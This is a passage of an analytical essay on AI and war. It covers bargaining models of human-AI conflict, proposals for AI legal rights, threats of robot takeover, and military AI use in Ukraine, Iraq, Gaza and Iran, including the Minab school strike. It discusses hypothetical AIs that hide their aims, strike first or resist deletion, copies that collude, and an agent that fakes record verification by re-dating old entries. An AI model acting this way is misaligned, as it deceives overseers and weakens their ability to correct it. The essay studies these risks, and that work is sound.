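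Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have almost no reason to bargain with them. AIs might gradually form a government, perhaps starting with strikes and shared funds, but Goldstein also counts a single powerful agent or a loosely organised rebellion inside a human state as a possible party to a war.

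Humans and AI agents are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them, because no one has fought such a war before. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, and engineers have little insight into how an AI system would carry out its plans. Some people may also refuse to believe that a machine can be an opponent. Suppose they put their own chance of winning at 100%, while the AI puts the humans' chance at 60%. In Fearon's bargaining model, a deal then exists only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting would be at least 40% of the value of what is in dispute.

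A war that did start would also be hard to limit. Goldstein gives each side a choice between limited and total war. If both limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies often expect restraint from each other because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. An AI may have neither, and the computers it runs on may be in human cities.

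### The human-AI commitment problem

Even two sides that agree on all the facts can go to war if one of them is growing stronger. Goldstein describes this problem in words, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose humans and an AI dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in both. If humans wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole first-period prize now.

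| What humans do | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight now | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Wait, then fight or get an equally poor deal | 1 | 0.2 − 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Wait, then get the best deal the AI would accept | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The last row follows from what the AI could get by fighting in the second period, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It would therefore never accept a deal that leaves humans more than 0.3. If the AI can dictate terms, humans get only 0.1, the same as they would get by fighting then, and waiting is worth 1.1 to them. In either case, humans do better by attacking now.

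Both sides would do better than war if they agreed that humans would get 0.8 of the prize in each period. Humans would receive 1.6 in total and the AI 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 if they fight now. But the deal leaves the AI only 0.2 in the second period, when it could get 0.7 by fighting. Humans can foresee this incentive to break the deal, so they don't believe the AI's promise to keep it, even if the promise is sincere.

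The result depends on how far the balance shifts. If humans could still win with probability 0.7 in the second period, waiting would bring them at least 1.6 and they would not attack. They also would not attack if their present chance were only 0.5, since fighting now would then be worth just 0.9. So humans are most tempted to attack when they are still strong and expect to become much weaker.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to speed up their own development. He regards sudden gains as especially dangerous because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts gradually. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power.

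Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch, and a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next war.

The AI can also foresee a human attack, and it could strike first or hide its strength and aims until it was safe. Hiding fits premise 5 of the power-seeking argument, but it fits the bargaining model badly, because a system that hides its aims can't openly make demands. Humans would not know they had an opponent, so they would not launch a preventive war, and the first sign of the conflict would be the AI's own move. Planners who take both theories seriously therefore have to prepare both for an AI that threatens and bargains and for one that appears obedient.

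### Making peace with an AI

Goldstein's remedies correspond to the causes of war he identifies. Better measurement of AI capabilities would reduce disagreement about who would win. A cap on capability growth would limit the shift in power. Designing AIs to resemble humans, or giving them a territory of their own (he suggests Antarctica), would create clearer boundaries for a limited war. He also proposes making AIs citizens of democracies or founding a democratic AI state, since democracies rarely fight each other.

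The two-period example supports the cap more directly than the other remedies, because a cap would prevent the fall from 0.8 to 0.2. But states that distrust each other would have to agree to it. A government that expected its rival to cheat would have a reason to cheat first, so the cap would replace a commitment problem between humans and AIs with one between states. The proposed AI state might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give the AIs a base to fight from.

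Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look to private law instead. At present an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company that can replace a system with one that serves it better has every reason to do so, and the system has a reason to resist. They represent the situation with the following payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
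| --- | --- | --- |
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The threat of punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted.

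A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it raises the AI's payoff from obeying exploitative owners to 1,500 and leaves the owners with 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to rebelling, which would bring it only 1,000, and the owners prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them only 3,000. But this peace is fragile because it depends on the size of the gain from a successful one-sided attack. If that gain were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work, since the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave its owners with less than 3,000.

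Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. These rights would allow trade, which creates new value. Suppose trade is worth 500 a year to each side, and a successful attack brings the attacker 2,000 more than peace without trade. Four years of trade would then make up the difference, and peace would be a stable outcome. Mutual attack would also be stable, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack, so each side has to trust the other to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help build that trust by signalling what humans intend.

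The plan requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at everything. In their example, an AI whose goal is to find ever more prime numbers pays people to maintain its computers because its own time is better spent finding primes. This works only as long as the AI is short of some resource that human workers do not also use up, and people need land and energy, as data centres do. Robots could also weaken the argument, since a robot that can repair computers competes with the people who would be paid to do it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would do little good if AIs no longer gained from paying humans.

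They also exclude the rights to self-improvement, uncontrolled copying and full privacy, because each could let AIs grow powerful or conceal how powerful they were. These exclusions are sensible for human safety, but according to the power-seeking argument, they cover some of the things an AI would find most useful for almost any goal. Under the deal, an AI would receive income but couldn't use it for several of the things that would help it most.

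Later proposals disagree about how far such rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour) and of the computing power they need. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. It argues that the law already balances rights against each other and would allow an off-switch, subject to due process. That may answer the legal objection, but it doesn't settle whether a system with a conflicting goal would obey a court.

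Armed forces are unlikely to give a targeting assistant a bank account or the right to sue them. They would also find it hard to trade openly with a system whose work is secret. If contract rights reduce the risk of conflict, they are more likely to do so for the general-purpose models that AI companies run than for military versions.

### Conflict between AI agents

An AI can fight another AI without being misaligned. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups of people each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs would also be in conflict. Such a conflict would still fall under the human-operator model, unless the AIs started or prolonged a fight because of their own goals.

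A small error in an agent's goal could be enough to cause a fight. Suppose two governments let AI agents manage standoffs between their ships, and each agent can insist or yield. If only one insists, its side gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both yield, nothing changes. If both insist, they fight, and each side loses 10. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each agent insists 10% of the time, so they fight in 1% of standoffs. Now suppose that training has left both agents with a goal that counts a fight as a loss of only 4. Each then insists 25% of the time, and they fight in about 6% of standoffs. The extra fights happen because the agents give less weight to the losses from a fight than their governments do, even though neither agent has deceived anyone or sought power. A government might need to see hundreds of standoffs to notice the difference.

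In principle, AI agents could avoid war better than human diplomats, because they could inspect each other's code to check whether a promise was sincere. But a navy that opened its software to an enemy would also reveal how to defeat it. The same problem kept Japan from explaining its war plan to Russia before 1904.

Agents might also cooperate in ways their controllers don't want. Ngo and colleagues warn that copies of a system could collude when developers use one copy to supervise another. Salib and Goldstein say that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as one decision-maker. If two rival states built their agents on the same freely available model, those agents might have more in common with each other than with their commanders. This is speculative, and differences in later training might well prevent it.

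Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, so that they think in very different ways and find it harder to rebel together. But he also argues that parties that analyse information differently are more likely to disagree about who would win a war. Diversity could therefore make a war between humans and a united group of AIs less likely, but wars among AIs more likely. *Against Coercion* proposes that its legal framework would protect AIs from each other as well as from humans. However, hostile states have no common authority that could enforce the framework for their military systems.

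### How an agent could obtain force

Mitre's imagined AGI acts only through computer networks. To use physical force, such an agent would have to rely on people, use machines that people have already built, or design weapons and gain access to a place that could make them.

An artificial agent with its own goals might gain military power without breaking into anything, because commanders may delegate decisions to software for its speed or because the enemy has done the same. Ngo and colleagues describe a civilian version, in which people give AI assistants more and more important decisions until the assistants effectively control large organisations. In an army, the same process could begin with software that ranks targets or schedules supplies. Each step might be reasonable on its own. By the time anyone noticed that the system had an unwanted goal, the staff might no longer be able to do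 the work without it.

An agent could use force without operating a weapon itself by persuading people. It could give an officer biased information, or gain the trust of people who have access that it lacks. Ngo and colleagues mention that many users of the chatbot Replika have become romantically attached to it. Like anyone checking an AI system, the officer would need an independent source of information, which could not be another copy of the same system.

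In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine the takeover of existing robots. They warn that a software update could one day put millions of robots, including cars, drones and household machines, under the control of an AI-enabled enemy. They compare this to an insider threat because the machines would already be inside homes, ports and factories when they turned hostile. If many robots shared a vulnerability, a single attacker could use them on a large scale. The robots' onboard AI could carry out the plan without constant instructions.

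Most of the RAND paper fits the human-operator model. Its table of threats lists hostile states, organised groups and individual criminals but omits AI systems acting on their own, although the text says that a misaligned or rogue AGI could also coordinate such an attack. A footnote excludes robots that an enemy state builds and uses in war. The paper is therefore mainly about robots that people buy for peaceful purposes, and it says little about how easily an agent could take over a military drone. Military drones are more directly dangerous because many already carry weapons, but armed forces have stronger reasons to protect their control links.

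The authors don't forecast when this could happen, and they note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. Their main concern is AGI combined with robots that move easily, handle objects well and carry powerful computers. They recommend building robots for particular jobs, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. These measures work against both a human hacker and a rogue AI, since a robot that can only mow lawns is of limited use to either. But general-purpose robots are attractive because they can do many jobs, and RAND's authors found few if any broad restrictions that would not risk making the country less competitive.

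### Do AI systems have goals of their own?

The AI-agency model depends on AI systems acquiring stable goals. Ngo and colleagues concede that it is an open question how far existing networks plan toward goals of their own. Researchers have found signs of planning in small networks that navigate or play games. Large language models can write plans and imitate people who have goals, but the same model may play a ruthless general in one conversation and a kind nurse in the next. If a model's apparent goals change with each request, it is not a lasting opponent that others could bargain with or fight.

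Ngo and colleagues reply that their argument only requires goal-directed planning to become more common over time. Planning is an efficient way to do long, complicated tasks, so developers have reasons to build systems that plan. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what developers will build, and a system could plan well without keeping the same goal from one task to the next. Laboratory experiments in which models resist changes to their goals are more direct evidence of whether systems keep their goals.

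A secret campaign to gain power needs a goal that survives many tasks and perhaps several rounds of retraining, while a system that controls weapons for an hour could start a fight with a goal that lasts only that hour. Doubts that AI systems would have stable goals therefore weaken the case for a patient takeover much more than the case for a sudden, violent mistake. Such a mistake is less alarming in one respect, because a system without lasting goals would have little reason to stop people from shutting it down afterwards.

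Some critics would say that AI systems have goals only as a figure of speech, as when we say a homing missile "wants" to reach its target. For their legal argument, Salib and Goldstein accept a thin definition, under which a system has goals if its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world. The power-seeking argument also requires that the system look for another way when someone blocks the first one, including ways its designers never considered. Engineers can test for this without settling anything about machine minds, by blocking a system's usual route to a result and seeing whether it stops, asks for help or finds a way around the block.

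Another objection is that AIs may have goals but won't have much power. In this view, AI spreads slowly through organisations, like other technologies, and can do only what people give it the access and equipment to do. Banks do not let one employee move all their money, however clever the employee is, and an army can similarly divide authority among several people and systems. This seems the strongest objection for the near future, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. The main reply is that competition may lead people to remove the limits themselves. Ngo and colleagues mention that companies and governments might gradually give up control for efficiency. Whether an armed force does so depends partly on what it buys and which permissions it grants, so premise 6 is partly a claim about human decisions.

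One complaint in the forum discussion is that the power-seeking argument "proves too much". Humans have goals too, and money and influence would help with nearly all of them, yet most people do not try to take over the world. The person replying says that most people are too weak to succeed, care somewhat about others, and cannot get everyone else to act with them. A perfectly united group that cared nothing for outsiders and was strong enough to defeat them might well try. The person replying admits that the outcome is hard to predict if only some of these conditions hold.

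That is a large concession, because real AI systems may well meet only some of the conditions. Ngo and colleagues expect that a system could learn several goals at once, including some that people would approve of, but they doubt that the good goals would always restrain the bad ones. A capable system with the goals of being honest and making money might find schemes that fit its own idea of honesty but not ours. Similarly, a military system might learn to spare civilians but distinguish them from fighters slightly differently than its commanders do.

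## What autonomous weapons have done in recent wars

In every recent case with a solid public record, people set the weapon's goal, but some set it far more precisely than others. A Ukrainian pilot picks out one truck, for example, while the crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode agrees in advance to shoot at whatever the software classifies as a missile. The more loosely people describe a target, the more the software determines what is hit, and the more easily the result can differ from what they wanted.

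### Terminal guidance on drones

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The last few hundred metres are the hardest to fly. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can cut the link as the drone descends. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and a truck driving at 50 km/h moves about 28 to 42 metres in that time. With terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone steers it over this last stretch.

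CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes an attack with a widely used guidance system called VGI-9:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code, without which the targeting function does not work.
2. The pilot flies toward the target area, watching the video and a reading of how badly jamming is disrupting the link.
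3. If jamming gets too strong on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks the software onto it.
5. The drone steers itself into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for example toward a tank's thinner armour. If the link has failed, the drone finishes the attack alone.

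Since a person chose the individual target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. But the person is needed only until lock-on. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to arrive. If the link fails during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if the truck's crew climbs out to surrender.

CSIS puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% without this guidance and around 70 to 80% with it. Elsewhere, the study separates ordinary pilots from very good ones. The last column below is the average number of drones needed for one success (1 divided by the success rate).

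| Attack | Success rate | Drones per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most missions, no terminal guidance | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, no terminal guidance | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The study relies on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators supplied the rates for unguided attacks. The key findings include the higher range but not who counted the strikes or how many there were, and manufacturers have an interest in a high number. CSIS also reports that guided attacks need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That may not be separate evidence, because dividing the figures in the table gives roughly the same result.

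Terminal guidance makes an ordinary pilot several times as likely to succeed, but a highly skilled one only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may not destroy it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* claims that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, whereas CSIS describes VGI-9 as able to hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Both claims could be true of different products. Terminal guidance seems likely to help a great deal against jamming, but the figure of 70 to 80% is closer to an informed estimate than a measurement.

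In 2024, Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones, of which about 10,000 were AI-enhanced. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, but this does not show how many they received. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that both Russia and Ukraine were adding limited machine learning to their drones, for tasks such as guidance and target lock, and that neither had fully AI-powered drones.

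### Weapons that pick the individual target

The next step is for the software to find the target. CSIS describes a module from the Ukrainian company ZIR that recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, and can lock on from a kilometre away. ZIR wants drones to search a zone and attack the targets they find there without radio contact. Another firm, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100 and has a similar plan, in which the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon because it would select which vehicle to attack, but people would still set its goal by choosing the area and the kinds of target.

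GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports Bondar's view that, as of early 2025, nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely.

Camouflage is one obstacle to automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. The rate of 70 to 80% is compatible with this because it measures how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already found. If both figures held for the same drone, it would find and hit fewer than 40% of the targets in its area. This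 estimate doesn't account for attacks on the wrong thing.

Much simpler software has picked targets for decades. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself on impact. The launch crew specifies the area to search and the types of enemy radar it may attack. The Harpy compares the radar signals it picks up with those stored types and dives on a match, without anyone selecting that particular radar. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the matching can be quite reliable, but the Harpy cannot detect whether the radar is parked beside a hospital. A later model, the Harop, sends video to an operator who can choose the target. The Harop has the better-known combat record because Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020.

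The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a March 2021 report, the panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, its operators could program it to attack without a data link.

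The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 selected any human target by itself. Its use of the word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and it identified nobody whom a Kargu-2 had killed while running autonomously. It described what the drone could do but not which mode it was in that day. Even if the drone attacked without a data link, a person might have locked it onto a target before losing contact, as in the Ukrainian procedure. The maker, STM, replied that the drone cannot attack until an operator picks a target, although the company had promoted the drone's autonomous features to buyers.

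### Air defence in automatic mode

Air-defence crews hand over more of the decision to fire to machines than almost anyone else, because an incoming missile may leave them only seconds. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, one after a deliberate human decision and one without. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them, so they fired in self-defence.

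On 2 April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying them was enough to launch interceptors, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. A human had approved the first mistaken launch, but nobody intended the order in this second case as permission to fire. In both cases, people had set the goal of stopping missiles, and the software misidentified an aircraft.

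The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted about 41,000 allied sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. If each Iraqi attack counts as one target, those two aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the eleven targets Patriot engaged. When real threats are rare and harmless objects are common, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. Armies that plan to use target-recognition software among civilian traffic face the same problem, with far more vehicles on the roads than there were aircraft over Iraq.

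### Target lists in Iran and Gaza

Decision-support systems affect many more strikes than autonomous weapons do. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Put together from published accounts, the chain runs roughly as follows:

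1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications send data to a single interface, and the software classifies possible targets.
2. Staff connect a possible target to an intelligence record. Many of these records come from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the law blog Völkerrechtsblog, officers are expected to check an outdated record against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery.
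3. The software ranks the targets, recommends weapons and assembles a strike package.
4. Staff review the legal grounds and the likely harm to civilians.
5. A commander approves the attack, and a crew launches the weapon.

A person gives the final approval, but the coordinates, label and priority they see come from the earlier steps. Military Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If so, the ranking and the argument for the strike came from the same source, and a reviewer who read both would not have had a second, independent opinion.

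According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven also identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Analysts can discard false detections, and many targets, such as buildings, come from existing files, so these figures don't mean that 40% of the strikes hit the wrong thing.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one about every 86 seconds. Such numbers don't prove that nobody could have checked the targets, though people often cite them as proof. Staff can prepare target files months ahead, and many people can work in parallel. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an hour would take about 42 people working around the clock for a day, which a large command could supply. Determining whether it did would require evidence about staffing and orders,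 not just the speed of the software.

In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that during the war in Gaza the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told Abraham that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. They said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had reportedly found that about 10% of the people in a sample had been marked wrongly. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

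The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If Abraham's sources are right, people still set the goal at every stage, choosing the score above which someone counted as a militant and deciding how many civilian deaths to accept. A lower threshold produces more targets, and according to the sources, commanders kept demanding more targets. Better software could have reduced the errors at any given threshold, but it would not have stopped commanders from lowering it.

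### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Iranian state media gave a higher toll. Officials told the New York Times that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible. By July the US government had not directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

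The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was inside the same compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Several news organisations report that US intelligence records still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, adds that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That failure could also have misled staff working entirely on paper, without AI.

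Most of what is known about the part AI played comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI. In the most specific version of this claim, from Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

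CNN's sources described a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs or people, but they suggest different remedies. The army needs better warnings and less trusting staff if the software failed to warn people who relied on it, but better warnings would be of little use if staff ignored the existing ones.

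It is unclear even what planners thought they were attacking. In a March Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said the approved target was a building identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Others describe the supposed target as a naval base.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike the company built tools to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that such an automatic check was feasible before the strike, though it does not show that the earlier software malfunctioned.

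Nobody has established that an AI system chose the school independently. The public also doesn't know whether a language model ranked this target or wrote a justification for it, or whether a person looked at a recent image of the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. The Pentagon had still not published it on 2 November, according to The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026), although officials had been saying for months that it was nearly complete.

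None of the competing accounts fits the AI-agency model. Even in the account that blames the software most, Maven listed a school as a target because its record was mislabeled, and people who wanted to destroy military targets trusted the listing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, blamed the command. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

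### AI agents on the staff

AI agents can connect steps that ranking and labelling software handles one at a time. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which it is developing with three of its regional commands. The contractors include Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

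The agents could shape the commander's choice despite that assurance. If there are forty reasonable ways to respond to an enemy movement and an agent presents three, the commander makes a real decision among the three, but the agent has already ruled out the other thirty-seven, and the commander may never learn what they were. The January 2026 strategy behind the project also set a wider scope, which Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes as running from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain.

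People who know the technology disagree about how well such agents will work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more. The argument is sound but limited. It doesn't rule out any particular staff task, because an agent can write out more steps or hand the calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried more about confident agents that nobody supervises, and mentioned one that wiped a company's live database.

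Supervising AI agents may be the harder problem for the Pentagon. A defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that there was widespread enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge. The article adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The number of agents alone could make it so. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google was introducing agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million, starting with routine jobs on unclassified networks.

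US Army Cyber Command is giving AI agents work closer to combat. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents and wants to use agents to operate, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was in the loop for all of this work for now. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that he also said none of the agents had "strayed" so far and that the command wanted to reduce the guardrails step by step. People who worry about power-seeking AI have described this gradual delegation, although here the commander is planning it openly and can still reverse it.

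A separate Army programme, meant to produce an agent for attacking enemy networks, would allow much less supervision. According to Help Net Security, the defence nonprofit developing the agent with the Army writes on its project page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Documents for contractors that The Intercept obtained add that it should contact the Army as little as possible. It is not known whether a working version exists. Limiting contact makes military sense because every message could give the agent away, but it also makes the agent harder for its operators to correct, whatever goal it is following.

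Language-model agents narrow the gap between the two threat models because they choose intermediate goals for themselves. A drone's image classifier can give a wrong answer but doesn't make plans, whereas an agent has to work out how to carry out an instruction given in words. Suppose a headquarters tells an agent to keep every record in a target database up to date. The agent finds thousands of records without recent imagery, so it clears the backlog the fastest way it can, by copying the old descriptions and putting today's date on them. Nobody in command wanted that, but the officers would see a database that appeared to be in perfect order. In another case like Minab, the target's record would appear to have been verified recently.

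This imaginary agent does not seek to rule anyone. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, would still class it as human-agency AI, because they sort systems by where their broad goals come from, and people gave this agent its broad goal. They add that many uses of such agents are still experimental. Their sensible distinction puts all known military agents in the human-agency category. But the harm in the example comes from a smaller goal that the agent adopted while pursuing the broad one, so the human-operator model's usual remedies only partly work. Clearer orders would help, but they could not list every shortcut that the staff would object to.

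Agents built on general-purpose models also have habits learned in training that the army did not conduct and may not be able to inspect. To be useful, they need wide access, including permission to read and change records. Neither of these makes an agent an enemy, but an army that installs one has created several of the conditions that the AI-agency model requires. The army's safety then depends more on what the agent learned in training and on whether officers can still stop it.

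### What outsiders can see

The public can usually learn that a weapon struck something, but the wreckage rarely shows how much a person decided, and a video of the impact doesn't show who chose the target. For a target list, an officer's signature may look the same whether they reviewed a target for twenty seconds or an hour. The crucial evidence is what the officer saw and how long they looked at it, which only the army can record.

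Manufacturers have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how autonomous their products are. Autonomy attracts buyers, especially when jamming defeats ordinary drones, but a company accused of selling killer robots would rather stress the operator's role, as STM did in response to the Libya report. Companies and armies also prefer to publish footage of hits, so success rates estimated from online videos are probably far too high.

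Armies too have mixed motives in what they say about their AI. Stressing human control reassures lawyers and allies, but after a disaster a commander may prefer to blame the software, while the software company blames the data. An army might also exaggerate what its AI can do to frighten an enemy, or keep the AI's real performance secret. Anonymous insiders, who provide most of what is known about Minab and Lavender, may be correcting the official story or protecting their own unit.

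These biases point in different directions, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that armies use more autonomy than they admit, or less. Secrecy also hides some countries' conduct more than others'. Minab is well covered because American officials talked to reporters and members of Congress demanded answers. Russian targeting errors get much less of that scrutiny, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that they are rare.

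Better records would help, but they are harder to keep with terminal guidance because the computer that made the last corrections blows up with the drone. Unless the pilot's equipment saved the video up to the moment of lock-on, even the pilot's own army can't check later which vehicle the pilot chose.

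## What controlled experiments show about operators and AI models

Unlike an outsider studying a real strike, an experimenter knows the right answer in advance and controls what the approving person sees. Experiments can therefore measure how often people overrule bad recommendations. Researchers can also put a language model in charge of a fictional country, or give it a reason to act against the organization using it, without hurting anyone. A limitation of these experiments is that they don't place participants in a real war.

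### Whether a human approver exercises control

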